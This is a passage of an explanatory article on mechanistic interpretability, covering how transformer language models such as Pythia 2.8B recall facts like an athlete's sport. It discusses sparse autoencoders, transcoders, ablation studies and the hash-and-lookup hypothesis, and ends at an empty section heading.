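# Why sparse dictionaries and circuit analysis give no clean account of how language models look up facts

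## What is fact lookup, and what would count as explaining it?

Language models reproduce many facts about the world when they predict how a text continues. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", even a fairly small model continues with "basketball". The prompt does not mention basketball, so the link between the man and the sport must come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. *Fact lookup* is the step in which a model turns the tokens of a name into a representation that contains facts about the named thing. Explaining it is a long-standing problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can understand. The Michael Jordan example comes from a December 2023 study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team of how the open model Pythia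 2.8B links about 1,500 athletes to their sports.

What has to happen inside the model before "basketball" comes out?

### Why half a name is not enough

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. "Michael Jordan" is two tokens, and neither alone determines the sport. Michael Phelps is a swimmer, and many people named Jordan are not professional basketball players. So something in the model has to respond only when the first name is Michael *and* the surname is Jordan. The DeepMind team therefore describes fact lookup as a table in which each entry is a logical AND over name tokens and yields an attribute, meaning a fact about the entity, such as the sport.

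Addition alone cannot do this. Suppose the model gave every first name and every surname its own basketball score and added the two. Then, taking Tim Duncan as a second basketball player,

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan),

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If the two real players clear some threshold, at least one of the two invented names clears it as well. To keep them apart the model needs a non-linear step, one whose response to two things together differs from the sum of its responses to each. The DeepMind team turned this into a measurement, the non-linear excess. Let A stand for "the first name is Michael", B for "the surname is Jordan", and E for the average value of some quantity inside the model:

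excess = E(A and B) − E(B without A) − E(A without B) + E(neither)

A quantity that only adds up the two tokens scores 0, a perfect AND scores 1, and an OR, which responds to either token, scores −1.

If a surname belongs to only one famous athlete, the model could get the athlete's sport from the surname's token alone. But most names share their parts with other names, so the model has to combine their tokens somewhere in the network.

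### The parts of the model involved

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

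x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, using a wide row of units called neurons. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP layer run in parallel, so the MLP layer takes x as input instead of x_mid. The only information it can use from other positions is what attention heads in earlier layers have copied.

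An MLP layer therefore cannot combine "Michael" with "Jordan" until an attention head has copied the first name to the position of the surname. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "of", so another head must later copy the sport there from the "Jordan" position. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes this idealised sequence, in which MLP layers between these two attention steps combine the names and retrieve the facts.

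An MLP layer is two matrix multiplications with a simple function between them:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Each neuron has one row of W_in and one column of W_out. The row determines what the neuron responds to, and the column is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The function σ is non-linear. Older models commonly used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, or GELU, a smoother version of it.

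*How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) works through how one neuron could store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. The example assumes that one direction in the vector space stands for the first name Michael and a perpendicular one for the surname Jordan, and that a vector scores 1 along a direction when the name applies. The neuron's input weights are the sum of the two directions, and its bias is −1. For Michael Jordan it computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan it computes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. For anyone with neither name the result is negative, and ReLU sets it to 0. The neuron's output column can then contain the direction for basketball, as well as those for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23.

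This is a teaching example, and Sanderson and Sun add that single neurons very rarely represent one such clean feature. It does show that an MLP layer can compute an AND. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 MLP layers, each with just under 50,000 neurons, and these layers hold about 116 billion of the model's 175 billion parameters. Neurons in many newer models are slightly more complicated. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes each one as multiplying two readings of the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate. When such a neuron's activation is strongly negative, it adds its output vector with the sign reversed.

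### Features, superposition and a current dispute

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. For example, "plays basketball" would be a feature. The further the residual stream at "Jordan" extends along that feature's direction, the more strongly the model represents the property.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more if they need only be close to right angles, say between 85 and 95 degrees. Sanderson and Sun report a viewer's calculation that the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3's residual stream have room for well over 40 billion such directions. In superposition, a model uses this room to represent more features than it has neurons or dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. Facts seem well suited to superposition, since there are always more of them to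 store. The overlap causes some interference between features, and each feature shows up as a pattern over many neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns.

For several years, most researchers thought superposition explained why neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. That view is now disputed. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the original evidence, and estimated that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the learned features meant to replace them. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the transcoder paper,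 cautions that understanding some of what a neuron does is far from guaranteeing a complete picture.

Readable neurons would help explain fact lookup, because one could then study W_in and W_out directly, but the explanation could still be long. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent related concepts, but that one usually has to change many of them to make the model get the fact wrong.

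### Probes, ablation and circuits

Nearly all work on the subject uses two simple tools. The first, a linear probe, is a classifier that predicts an attribute from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. To test whether activations encode an athlete's sport, researchers train the probe on some athletes and check it on others. If it does well on the new names, the activations of basketball players must share some direction. This shows that the information is present, but not whether any later part of the model uses it.

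Ablation tests whether a model uses a component by replacing the component's activation with an average, a zero or a value from another prompt. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) explains the basic inference that if setting a neuron to zero leaves a model unable to recall a country's capital, the neuron played a role in recalling it. It is harder to tell how large a role, because the measured effect depends on the replacement. For example, one neuron in Pythia 2.8B responds mainly to baseball players. The model's loss (a measure of prediction error) on those players rose from 0.167 to 0.284 when the DeepMind team replaced the neuron's activation with an average, and to 0.559 when they replaced it with zero.

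With enough such tests, researchers try to assemble a circuit, which is a graph of model components or features that together carry out a task. They hope that a small part of the network accounts for most of the behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features do lie in superposition, someone has to recover them before drawing a circuit out of them. A sparse dictionary is any method that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which learns to reproduce an activation x from itself:

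z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has far more entries than x, one for each feature in the dictionary, and most of them should be zero on any given input. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term punishes a poor copy. The second is the sum of all feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses, and it pushes most of them to zero. The two terms pull against each other. With a large λ only a few features are active at once, which makes the result easier to read and the copy worse; a small λ gives a better copy made of more pieces. Something is always left over, the reconstruction error:

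ε = x − x̂

One can add ε back and recover x exactly, but ε is just a vector. No feature in the dictionary describes it.

A transcoder has the same two equations and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output, so its training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Its reconstruction error is MLP(x) − TC(x). To judge one, Dunefsky and colleagues counted how many features were active on an average token, then put the transcoder in the place of the MLP layer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They also compared legibility. They drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on one layer of Pythia-410M, and tried to interpret them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's.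 That is a small sample from one layer, but it gives no sign that transcoder features are harder to read.

The reason for preferring transcoders lies in tracing computation. Suppose an SAE placed before an MLP layer finds the features "first name Michael" and "surname Jordan", and another SAE placed after it finds "plays basketball". These label what goes in and what comes out. In between sit thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linearity, and a typical SAE feature touches a great many of them. The standard estimate of how much an earlier feature z contributes to a later feature z′ is

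z · ∂z′/∂z = z · (∂z′/∂y) · (∂y/∂z)

where y is the output of the MLP layer. The last factor changes with the input, because it depends on which neurons happen to be active. So a connection measured on "Michael Jordan" may not hold for "Michael Phelps". Dunefsky and colleagues give the case of a feature for Polish surnames that turns out to drive some later feature on one input. That single result leaves open whether English surnames would drive it too, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without effect. Averaging over many inputs gives a general figure but loses the importance of the connection on any particular one.

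With a transcoder in place of each MLP layer, the direct contribution of feature i in an earlier layer to the input of feature j in a later one is

z_i(x) · (d_i · e_j)

Here d_i is the direction that feature i writes and e_j is the direction that feature j reads. The first factor depends on the prompt, while the second is computed from the weights and is the same for every prompt. A similar calculation links features to the vocabulary. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest links included "owsky", "kowski" and "chenko", so Dunefsky and colleagues could guess from the weights alone that it responds to Eastern European, mainly Polish, surnames.

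*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) says that transcoder features "bridge over" the non-linearities of the MLP layer and replace their computation. This is a problem for explaining fact lookup, because an AND over name tokens needs a non-linearity, and the transcoder replaces the ones in the model's MLP layers. A transcoder could have a feature that turns on for "Michael Jordan" and writes "plays basketball" in one step, while the layer's own neurons reach nearly the same output through a quite different combination. The trace would then describe the transcoder correctly but be misleading about how the model looks up the fact.

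### What a clean account would be

A clean account of fact lookup would consist of a small set of intermediate steps, each with a meaning, that together predict the model's output and the effects of interventions. A list of 1,500 athletes with their sports predicts the model's answers very well, but it isn't a clean account because it contains nothing about the model's internal workings. A printout of all the weights also falls short. It determines every answer and the result of every possible ablation, but no reader learns anything from it.

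Anthropic's interpretability team historically focused on an ambition of this kind, which was to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The team has since shifted its emphasis to work with nearer uses in safety. The standard needs some defence, since *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) fairly objects that empirical work in the field may rest on unexamined assumptions about what a good explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) offers a rubric close to the standard used here. It gives the highest marks to explanations that are concise and causal from end to end, and that make clear, falsifiable predictions.

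Suppose the proposed explanation is that the model first forms a feature meaning "this is Michael Jordan" and then uses it to retrieve facts about him. Removing that feature should stop the model from answering that Jordan played basketball, and probably also that he played for the Chicago Bulls. Replacing it with the corresponding feature for the baseball player Babe Ruth should make the model answer "baseball". Neither change should affect the model's answer that Michael Phelps is a swimmer. If the interventions have different results, the explanation is wrong, even if its feature labels seem sensible.

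Interventions matter this much because an explanation can easily match a model's outputs without describing its mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues study a single prompt, they add the reconstruction errors back into their substitute model so that it reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly. They point out that the two models may still use different mechanisms. To check, they perturb a feature and compare the effects in the original model with those the graph of features predicts. They report general qualitative agreement, with some deviations. *Faithfulness*, in this sense, is how well an explanation describes the mechanism the model uses.

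The demand that each step have a meaning is also weaker than it looks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so a set of well-labelled features may be one of several that fit. Beckmann runs into a related difficulty with the word "recall". Any matrix multiplication can count as combining many inputs into each output, or as retrieving a stored vector for each input, and the arithmetic is identical. Beckmann's suggested remedy is a ratio for each output feature k,

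CR_k = max_i |w_ik| / Σ_i |w_ik|

where w_ik is the weight from input feature i. It comes close to 1 when a single input dominates, which would suggest retrieval, and close to 0 when many inputs contribute. Beckmann proposes the ratio without having tried it on a trained model. It also requires a list of features to begin with, so any fault in the sparse dictionary would pass straight into it.

There is no agreed number for how "small" an explanation must be. The facts can hardly be compressed, since knowing Tim Duncan's sport barely helps you predict anyone else's. The requirement to be small can therefore only apply to the procedure the model uses to find a fact, and the number of facts should not count against an explanation.

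### Where, what and how

Much confusion about whether researchers "understand" fact lookup comes from treating three separate things to explain as one. The first is *where* lookup happens, meaning at which token positions and in which layers. Researchers usually study this with ablation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that finding the location does not reveal how the model computes or represents the information. It also cautions that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism, because transformers often process the same information redundantly.

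Another question is *what* the lookup produces, meaning which attributes the residual stream contains afterwards and in what form. Probes are suited to this question, and so are SAEs, which describe a state of the model without having to explain how the model reached it. The last question is *how* the weights turn name tokens into attributes. An answer has to explain what the non-linear part of the MLP layers computes, in terms of either the neurons or a substitute shown to work as they do, and this is where the criteria for a clean account are hardest to meet.

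Success on the first two does not guarantee success on the third. The DeepMind team narrowed the lookup of athletes' sports to five MLP layers and could read the sport from their output with a linear classifier, but judged that it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer what those layers do.

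## How much of the recall circuit has been traced?

Researchers understand the parts of the model on either side of those five layers much better. They can follow the pieces of a name to its last token, and the sport from there to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, set out the general picture that later studies build on. They used two older models, GPT-2 XL with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, and gave each about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Each prompt has a subject and a relation. In "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple", the subject is "Beats Music" and the relation is "is owned by".

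### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Geva and colleagues used a method they call attention knockout, which cuts attention connections between token positions, and observed the effect on the answer. An attention head gives every earlier position a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the final token can no longer read from that position in that layer. Information blocked in one layer could still cross in the next, so they blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

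Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered that probability by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. So the final token receives information about the relation before information about the subject, regardless of which came first in the sentence.

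Geva and colleagues examined what the model stores at the subject's last token by converting the residual stream there into a ranking of the vocabulary and taking the top 50 tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. That share fell by about 88% when they zeroed the early MLP layers, ten at a time, but by less than 30% when they did the same to attention. They call this stage enrichment. It makes sense that the model would retrieve many facts at once, because at "Montana" it has not yet processed the words that specify which fact is needed.

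The last stage is extraction. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer wrote a vector to the final token in which the model's eventual answer ranked first among all tokens. MLP layers did so in 31.3%. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention must select it from many candidates.

These figures depend on translating internal vectors into vocabulary tokens, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge is only approximate, especially in early layers. The stages are also not perfectly separate. In about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the attention head's own weights linked a token of the subject to the answer, which suggests that some facts are stored in attention heads.

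### Contributions that add up

On this account, the relation determines which attribute the heads fetch. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) examined individual heads, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, and found a cruder arrangement. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The residual stream is a sum, so one can calculate how much each head adds to each logit and split that amount by the position the head was reading from.

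Some attention heads read almost only from the subject and promote its attributes, even when the prompt is about a different attribute. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Others read from the relation and promote a whole class of answers, such as countries, regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the final token promote many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject supports "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation supports "Italy" and "Spain", so "Italy" is the only answer supported by both.

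Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components with clearly different outputs each raise the correct logit, even if none would pick the right answer alone. They compare it to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A model could add 1 if the number is even, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, although no single part of the model tests for divisibility by 6.

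The evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, and a fact counted as known if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens. But the account explains why related wrong answers, such as other countries or other facts about the subject, often rank high. It may also help explain why models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", since this route runs only from the subject to the attribute.

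Researchers tracing circuits often measure success by comparing the logit of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as basketball against baseball. Components that raise the logits of all sports equally don't affect this comparison, so the resulting circuit omits them. The athlete study also used this measure, so its circuit explains how the model picks the right sport, but not how it determines that the answer should be a sport.

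### The athlete study

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) wanted a narrow case of lookup that they could analyze completely, so they studied how a model recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They chose athletes because recognizing a name requires an AND over its tokens, and because each sport has hundreds of examples. They used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task well for many athletes. Every prompt began with a worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the athlete in question. The example improved the model's performance considerably, and golf did not bias it towards any of the three answers.

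The team started with several thousand athletes from the public database Wikidata and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. This filter may bias the sample. Suppose the model knew nothing about 1,000 of the athletes and guessed. It would be right about 333 times, and a filter that only required correct answers would count these guesses as stored facts. The 50% threshold makes such cases rarer, but some may remain, and they involve no lookup. The filter also makes the full model's accuracy 100% by construction.

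The team then replaced one part of the model after another with something simpler, starting from the output. For each head and MLP layer at the final token, they swapped in its output from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. They let the change affect the logits directly but not through later layers. Only a few components mattered much. The most important head, L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16), reads from the last token of the name and adds the sport at the end of the prompt. It also writes information at the name itself that the next five most important heads rely on.

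With its attention weights fixed, a head only multiplies the vector it reads by a matrix, W_OV. Let u_s be the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of sport s. Then one can calculate what L16H20 would contribute to each sport:

score_s(x) = u_s · W_OV (x − x̄)

Here x is the residual stream at the last name token and x̄ is its average. The prediction is the sport with the highest score. This is a linear probe built from the model's own weights rather than trained on labelled athletes, which makes it harder to overfit. When Google DeepMind's team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this probe, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Part of the loss probably comes from long names that the model recognises before their last token, because L16H20 sometimes reads from an earlier token.

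The same probe can be moved to earlier layers to see when the sport appears. It was right for about 90% of athletes at layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. Some later MLP layers, such as 8, 11 and 13, still have a strong effect on what L16H20 reads. The team hypothesizes that these layers amplify information already there.

Next the team gave the model only a start-of-text marker and the name, without the golf example or the question, and the probe did only slightly worse. The model evidently looks up an athlete's sport whenever it reads the name. The team also replaced the outputs of all attention heads from layer 2 onwards with averages. With both changes, the probe reached 94% if the remaining MLP layers ran up to layer 15, and 85% if they stopped at layer 6. But ablating the attention heads in layer 0 or layer 1 severely damaged performance, as expected if these heads bring the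 first name to the surname.

That left the first two layers. MLP layer 1 matters little, since replacing its output with an average only lowered the 85% to 81%. Attention and MLP run in parallel in Pythia, so the only input to MLP layer 0 is the embedding of the current token, the vector that stands for the token before any processing. A second table of embeddings could therefore replace MLP layer 0 without changing any output.

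For names of exactly two tokens, the team also fixed the attention weights at their averages. The input to layer 2 then becomes a plain sum:

h = E_first(Michael) + E_last(Jordan) + b

E_first and E_last are tables with one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and b is constant. The two tables' vectors lie in different parts of the space, so the model can distinguish Duncan as a first name from Duncan as a surname. The whole simplified model was right for 86% of these athletes, which is not an improvement on 81% because the 86% figure excludes longer names.

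| What is left of the model | Names | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | all | 100%, because of the filter |
| L16H20 probe in place of layer 16 onwards | all | 98% |
| Probe moved to layer 6 | all | about 90% |
| No context, no attention from layer 2, MLP layers up to 15 | all | 94% |
| The same, stopping at layer 6 | all | 85% |
| The same, without MLP layer 1 | all | 81% |
| Sum of two embeddings, MLP layers 2 to 6, probe | two tokens only | 86% |

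### What remains

The part of the circuit still unexplained is five MLP layers with about 10,000 neurons each. Their input is the sum of two embeddings, one for each name, and a linear readout of that sum reveals no more about the sport than the separate names do. These layers must therefore compute everything that distinguishes "Michael Jordan" from "Michael" plus "Jordan". Nanda and colleagues could not trace this computation to a single layer or to particular neurons, and their tests of two possible mechanisms left most of it unexplained.

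The boundaries of this block are partly a matter of choice. Accuracy rises fairly steadily from layer 4 to layer 15, so the team could have ended the block at almost any layer in that range. They chose layer 6 because the gains shrink after about layer 5. The block also gets wrong about one in seven of the athletes that the full model gets right, so even a perfect explanation of the block would not fully explain the model's recall. The team concedes that 1,500 facts are few for 50,000 neurons. Many different accounts of what the neurons do could fit so little data.

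The outer parts of the circuit still come close to a clean account.

In a later review, Nanda counted this circuit analysis among the most trustworthy studies of factual recall, but admitted to bias and had seen little work build on it. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) write in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that researchers have identified the crucial role of MLP layers, but that how these layers store facts is still unclear.

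### Do newer models work the same way?

GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia date from 2019 to 2023. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the older kind of experiment on 17 open models, including newer ones from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They added noise to the subject's embedding so that the model no longer produced the answer, then restored the clean output of one component at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. In the GPT models and most Llama models, the early MLP layers at the subject's last token had the largest effect, as the three-stage picture predicts. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had a large effect.

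Another of their tests, however, suggests that the MLP layers matter more than attention. They restored the whole residual stream at a layer but kept either the attention or the MLP outputs corrupted, concentrating on the layers that had seemed most important. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, corrupting attention removed only 8% of the restored effect, while corrupting the MLP layers removed 84%. For GPT-2 XL the figures were 31% and 70%, so by this measure the older model depends more on attention than Qwen does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underrates attention, because information can take other routes around a blocked layer. They place more trust in a test that zeroes a component's output in five consecutive layers. In that test, blocking early attention did substantial damage in most Qwen models.

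Any model that assembles names from several tokens needs early attention to some extent, and it was essential in Pythia as well. Damage from blocking it therefore doesn't show that attention layers store the facts. However, Choe and colleagues also ran the restoration test on 100 single-token subjects, which need no assembly, and early attention still stood out in the Qwen-based models they tried. They couldn't explain this by the width of the MLP layers, the number of heads or the size of the vocabulary. The results also don't separate the model families clearly. Llama-3.2-3B behaved more like Qwen when they zeroed outputs, one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results, and they used only 100 facts per model. It seems safest to conclude that early MLP layers matter in all these families, and that some Qwen models may carry out more of the recall in attention layers.

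The extraction stage may have changed more. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for lists, such as three cities in a given country or three films with a given actor. Early MLP layers at the subject still had a strong effect. But in the middle layers, attention mainly copied the subject itself to the final token, and later MLP layers at that token promoted the possible answers. In Pythia, Chughtai and colleagues had found that MLP layers at the final token promoted answers of the right type without favoring the correct one.

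Listing several answers is harder than recalling a single fact, and attention did promote some answers directly when the question was about cities. Yan and Jia also read the outputs by translating them into vocabulary tokens, which could miss facts that attention carries in another form. But if the late MLP layers do retrieve some of the answers, lookup in these models continues past the end of the name, and a block of early layers like the one in Pythia would contain only part of the lookup.

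## Does the model recognise a name in one step or in several?

The five unexplained MLP layers in Pythia 2.8B turn the sum of two vectors, one for each part of the name, into a residual stream from which a linear probe can read the sport. Google DeepMind's team tested two ideas about how they do this. In *single-step detokenization*, individual neurons each detect combinations of name tokens and write out the facts directly. In *hash and lookup*, early layers give each name a code nearly unrelated to those of other names, and later layers map the codes to attributes. The team stated both ideas in an extreme form so that experiments could contradict them, and expected neither to be exactly right.

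### One neuron, many names

Detokenization means turning tokens back into units of meaning, such as words or names. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched Pythia models for neurons that do this for 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security". It found many neurons that responded to one of these phrases but not to either word in other combinations. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Such a neuron is ambiguous on its own, but adding up the activations of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word combinations in the data.

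Athletes' names could work the same way. Suppose a neuron computes

ReLU(Michael + Tim + Jordan + Duncan − 1)

where each word stands for 1 if that name is present and 0 if not. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan, 1 for Tim Duncan and 0 for Michael Phelps. But it is also 1 for Michael Duncan and for Tim Jordan. In logical terms, the neuron tests for (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan). It also writes out facts about both players whenever it fires, so on "Michael Jordan" it adds some facts about Tim Duncan.

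Adding more neurons can outweigh these errors. Suppose a second neuron covers Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth. It fires by mistake for Michael Ruth and Babe Jordan, but not for Tim Jordan. With ten such neurons, each pairing Michael Jordan with a different athlete, the name "Michael Jordan" activates all ten and "Tim Jordan" only one. For "Michael Jordan", the neurons write his facts ten times and each of the other athletes' facts once. This scheme uses superposition, because each neuron covers multiple athletes and each athlete is covered by multiple neurons. A separate neuron for every athlete would avoid the errors but require more neurons.

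### Why a shared neuron confuses names

Better weights could not prevent the mix-up between Michael Jordan and Michael Duncan. Before a neuron in Pythia applies its non-linear function, it computes a weighted sum of its input plus a bias, f(x) = w·x + c. The input to the five layers is a sum of two embeddings, so f is one score for the first name plus one for the surname and a constant. As with any scores that simply add up,

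f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

Geometrically, the four names are the corners of a parallelogram, with the two real players' names at opposite corners. Any function of this form has the same average over that pair of corners as over the other pair.

A neuron that fires for both real players must therefore also fire for at least one of the invented names, whatever w and c are.

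A whole layer can avoid this constraint, for example by using one neuron for Michael Jordan and another for Tim Duncan. The constraint matters only when one neuron has to handle several people, which is unavoidable in a model that stores many facts in few neurons.

### Scrambling the names first

A hash function turns any input into an output that looks random, so even similar inputs get unrelated outputs. If early layers did this to names, the code for "Michael Jordan" would be nearly perpendicular to the code for "Michael Duncan", even though the names share a token. A later neuron could then use the sum of all basketball players' codes as its input weights. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would each score about 1 on this neuron, and Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan about 0. The parallelogram constraint would no longer apply, because the codes would not be sums of a first-name part and a surname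 part.

The scrambling does not require any knowledge of athletes, and even an untrained MLP layer should do it fairly well. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, built a layer by hand that shows how this can work. Each of its neurons multiplies two random readings of the input:

φ_r(x) = (a_r · x)(g_r · x)

The vectors a_r and g_r are random, so all the facts are stored in the output matrix. This matrix is the sum, over all facts, of the product of the answer's vector and the input's code, Σ v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ. Given a new input z, the layer in effect compares z with every stored input k_i and returns a mixture of the answers, weighted by how closely each answer's input resembles z. With many neurons, this weight is close to (k_i · z)², the square of the dot product of the two inputs.

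Squaring separates the stored names from mixed ones such as "Michael Duncan". If the vectors for Michael, Tim, Jordan and Duncan all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, "Michael Jordan" has a similarity of 2 to itself, 1 to any name that shares one part with it, and 0 to "Tim Duncan". The next table gives the sum of each name's similarities to the two stored basketball players, with and without squaring them first.

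| Name | Plain similarity | Squared similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Squaring makes the real players score twice as much as the invented ones; without it, they all score the same. Both stages fit into a single MLP layer, with the hashing in the input weights and the lookup in the output weights. Garcia and colleagues prove that such a layer can store a number of facts almost proportional to its number of weights, which is about as many as any method allows.

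The Google DeepMind team imagined the two stages in separate layers of Pythia, which makes the hypothesis easier to test. The two ideas then lead to different expectations:

| | Single-step detokenization | Hash and lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Between name and facts | Nothing | A code for the whole name |
| Do later MLP layers need the output of earlier ones? | No, one layer could do all the work | Yes |
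| Neurons behind different facts about one person | The same for every fact | Possibly different for each fact |
| Unknown names | Fewer neurons fire | The hashing layers treat them like known names |
| The sport becomes readable | Bit by bit, as each layer adds its share | Suddenly, where lookup begins |

### Three tests of the single step

If every important neuron reads the name tokens directly, the five MLP layers should not depend on one another. To check this, Google DeepMind's team took each pair of layers and replaced the earlier layer's input to the later one with an average. Later attention heads still received the earlier layer's true output. Performance fell considerably, especially when the earlier layer was layer 2, so later MLP layers do use something that layer 2 computes. The effect was clearer in the model's loss than in its accuracy, which changes only when another answer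 becomes more likely than the right one.

This result alone would not rule out a single step. Layer 2 might, for example, double the surname's embedding for every name. The later layers would then depend on the doubled embedding, and replacing it with an average would disrupt them even though layer 2 had not recognised anyone.

A more direct test used several facts about the same person. A neuron that detects "Michael" and "Jordan" together and writes out everything known about him should matter equally for all of those facts. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model got right. They ablated every neuron in the five layers, one at a time, at the "Jordan" token, and recorded how the log probability of each right answer changed. They then checked, for each pair of facts, whether the neurons that mattered for one also mattered for the other. The effects were almost uncorrelated,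 except for a moderate correlation between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft (1984) and the year he played in the Olympics (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

Other neurons may compensate when one is removed, which would distort these measurements. The test also covers only one athlete. But under the simple form of the hypothesis, the neurons work independently, so removing them one at a time should reveal a common pattern. At the least, any neuron that detects Michael Jordan seems to write out only some of his facts.

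In the last test, the team looked for the neurons that compute the AND of the two names. They used the non-linear excess, which is 0 for anything that only adds up the two tokens and 1 for a perfect AND. They averaged over some 10,000 names, made by combining about 100 first names with about 100 surnames.

They measured the excess of each neuron before and after its GELU. If a neuron receives only a sum of name tokens, its excess is 0 before the GELU, and the neuron itself must have produced any excess afterwards. If it receives the result of an AND from an earlier layer, the excess is already there before the GELU, and the neuron may only pass it on. They kept the neurons whose excess increased and multiplied each increase by the neuron's direct effect on L16H20, the attention head that reads the sport. For each athlete, they added up these products and divided the sum by the total excess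 that reached the probe.

If single-step detokenization were right, the ratio should be close to 100%, but the median was about 23%. So for a typical athlete, less than a quarter of what distinguishes the full name from its parts came from neurons that computed the AND directly and sent it straight to the head. Much of the rest must have gone through an intermediate step.

The team had reservations about this experiment because it takes a difference of differences of differences and involved many subjective choices about which neurons to count. One choice was to treat any negative excess before the GELU as zero. A GELU's output can be slightly negative, and the model might use that part of the curve to build an AND. But the ratio was still far below 1 when the team tried to allow for this. Together with the nearly uncorrelated facts, this result is strong evidence against the single step,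 although neither experiment would be conclusive alone.

### Do the early layers hash?

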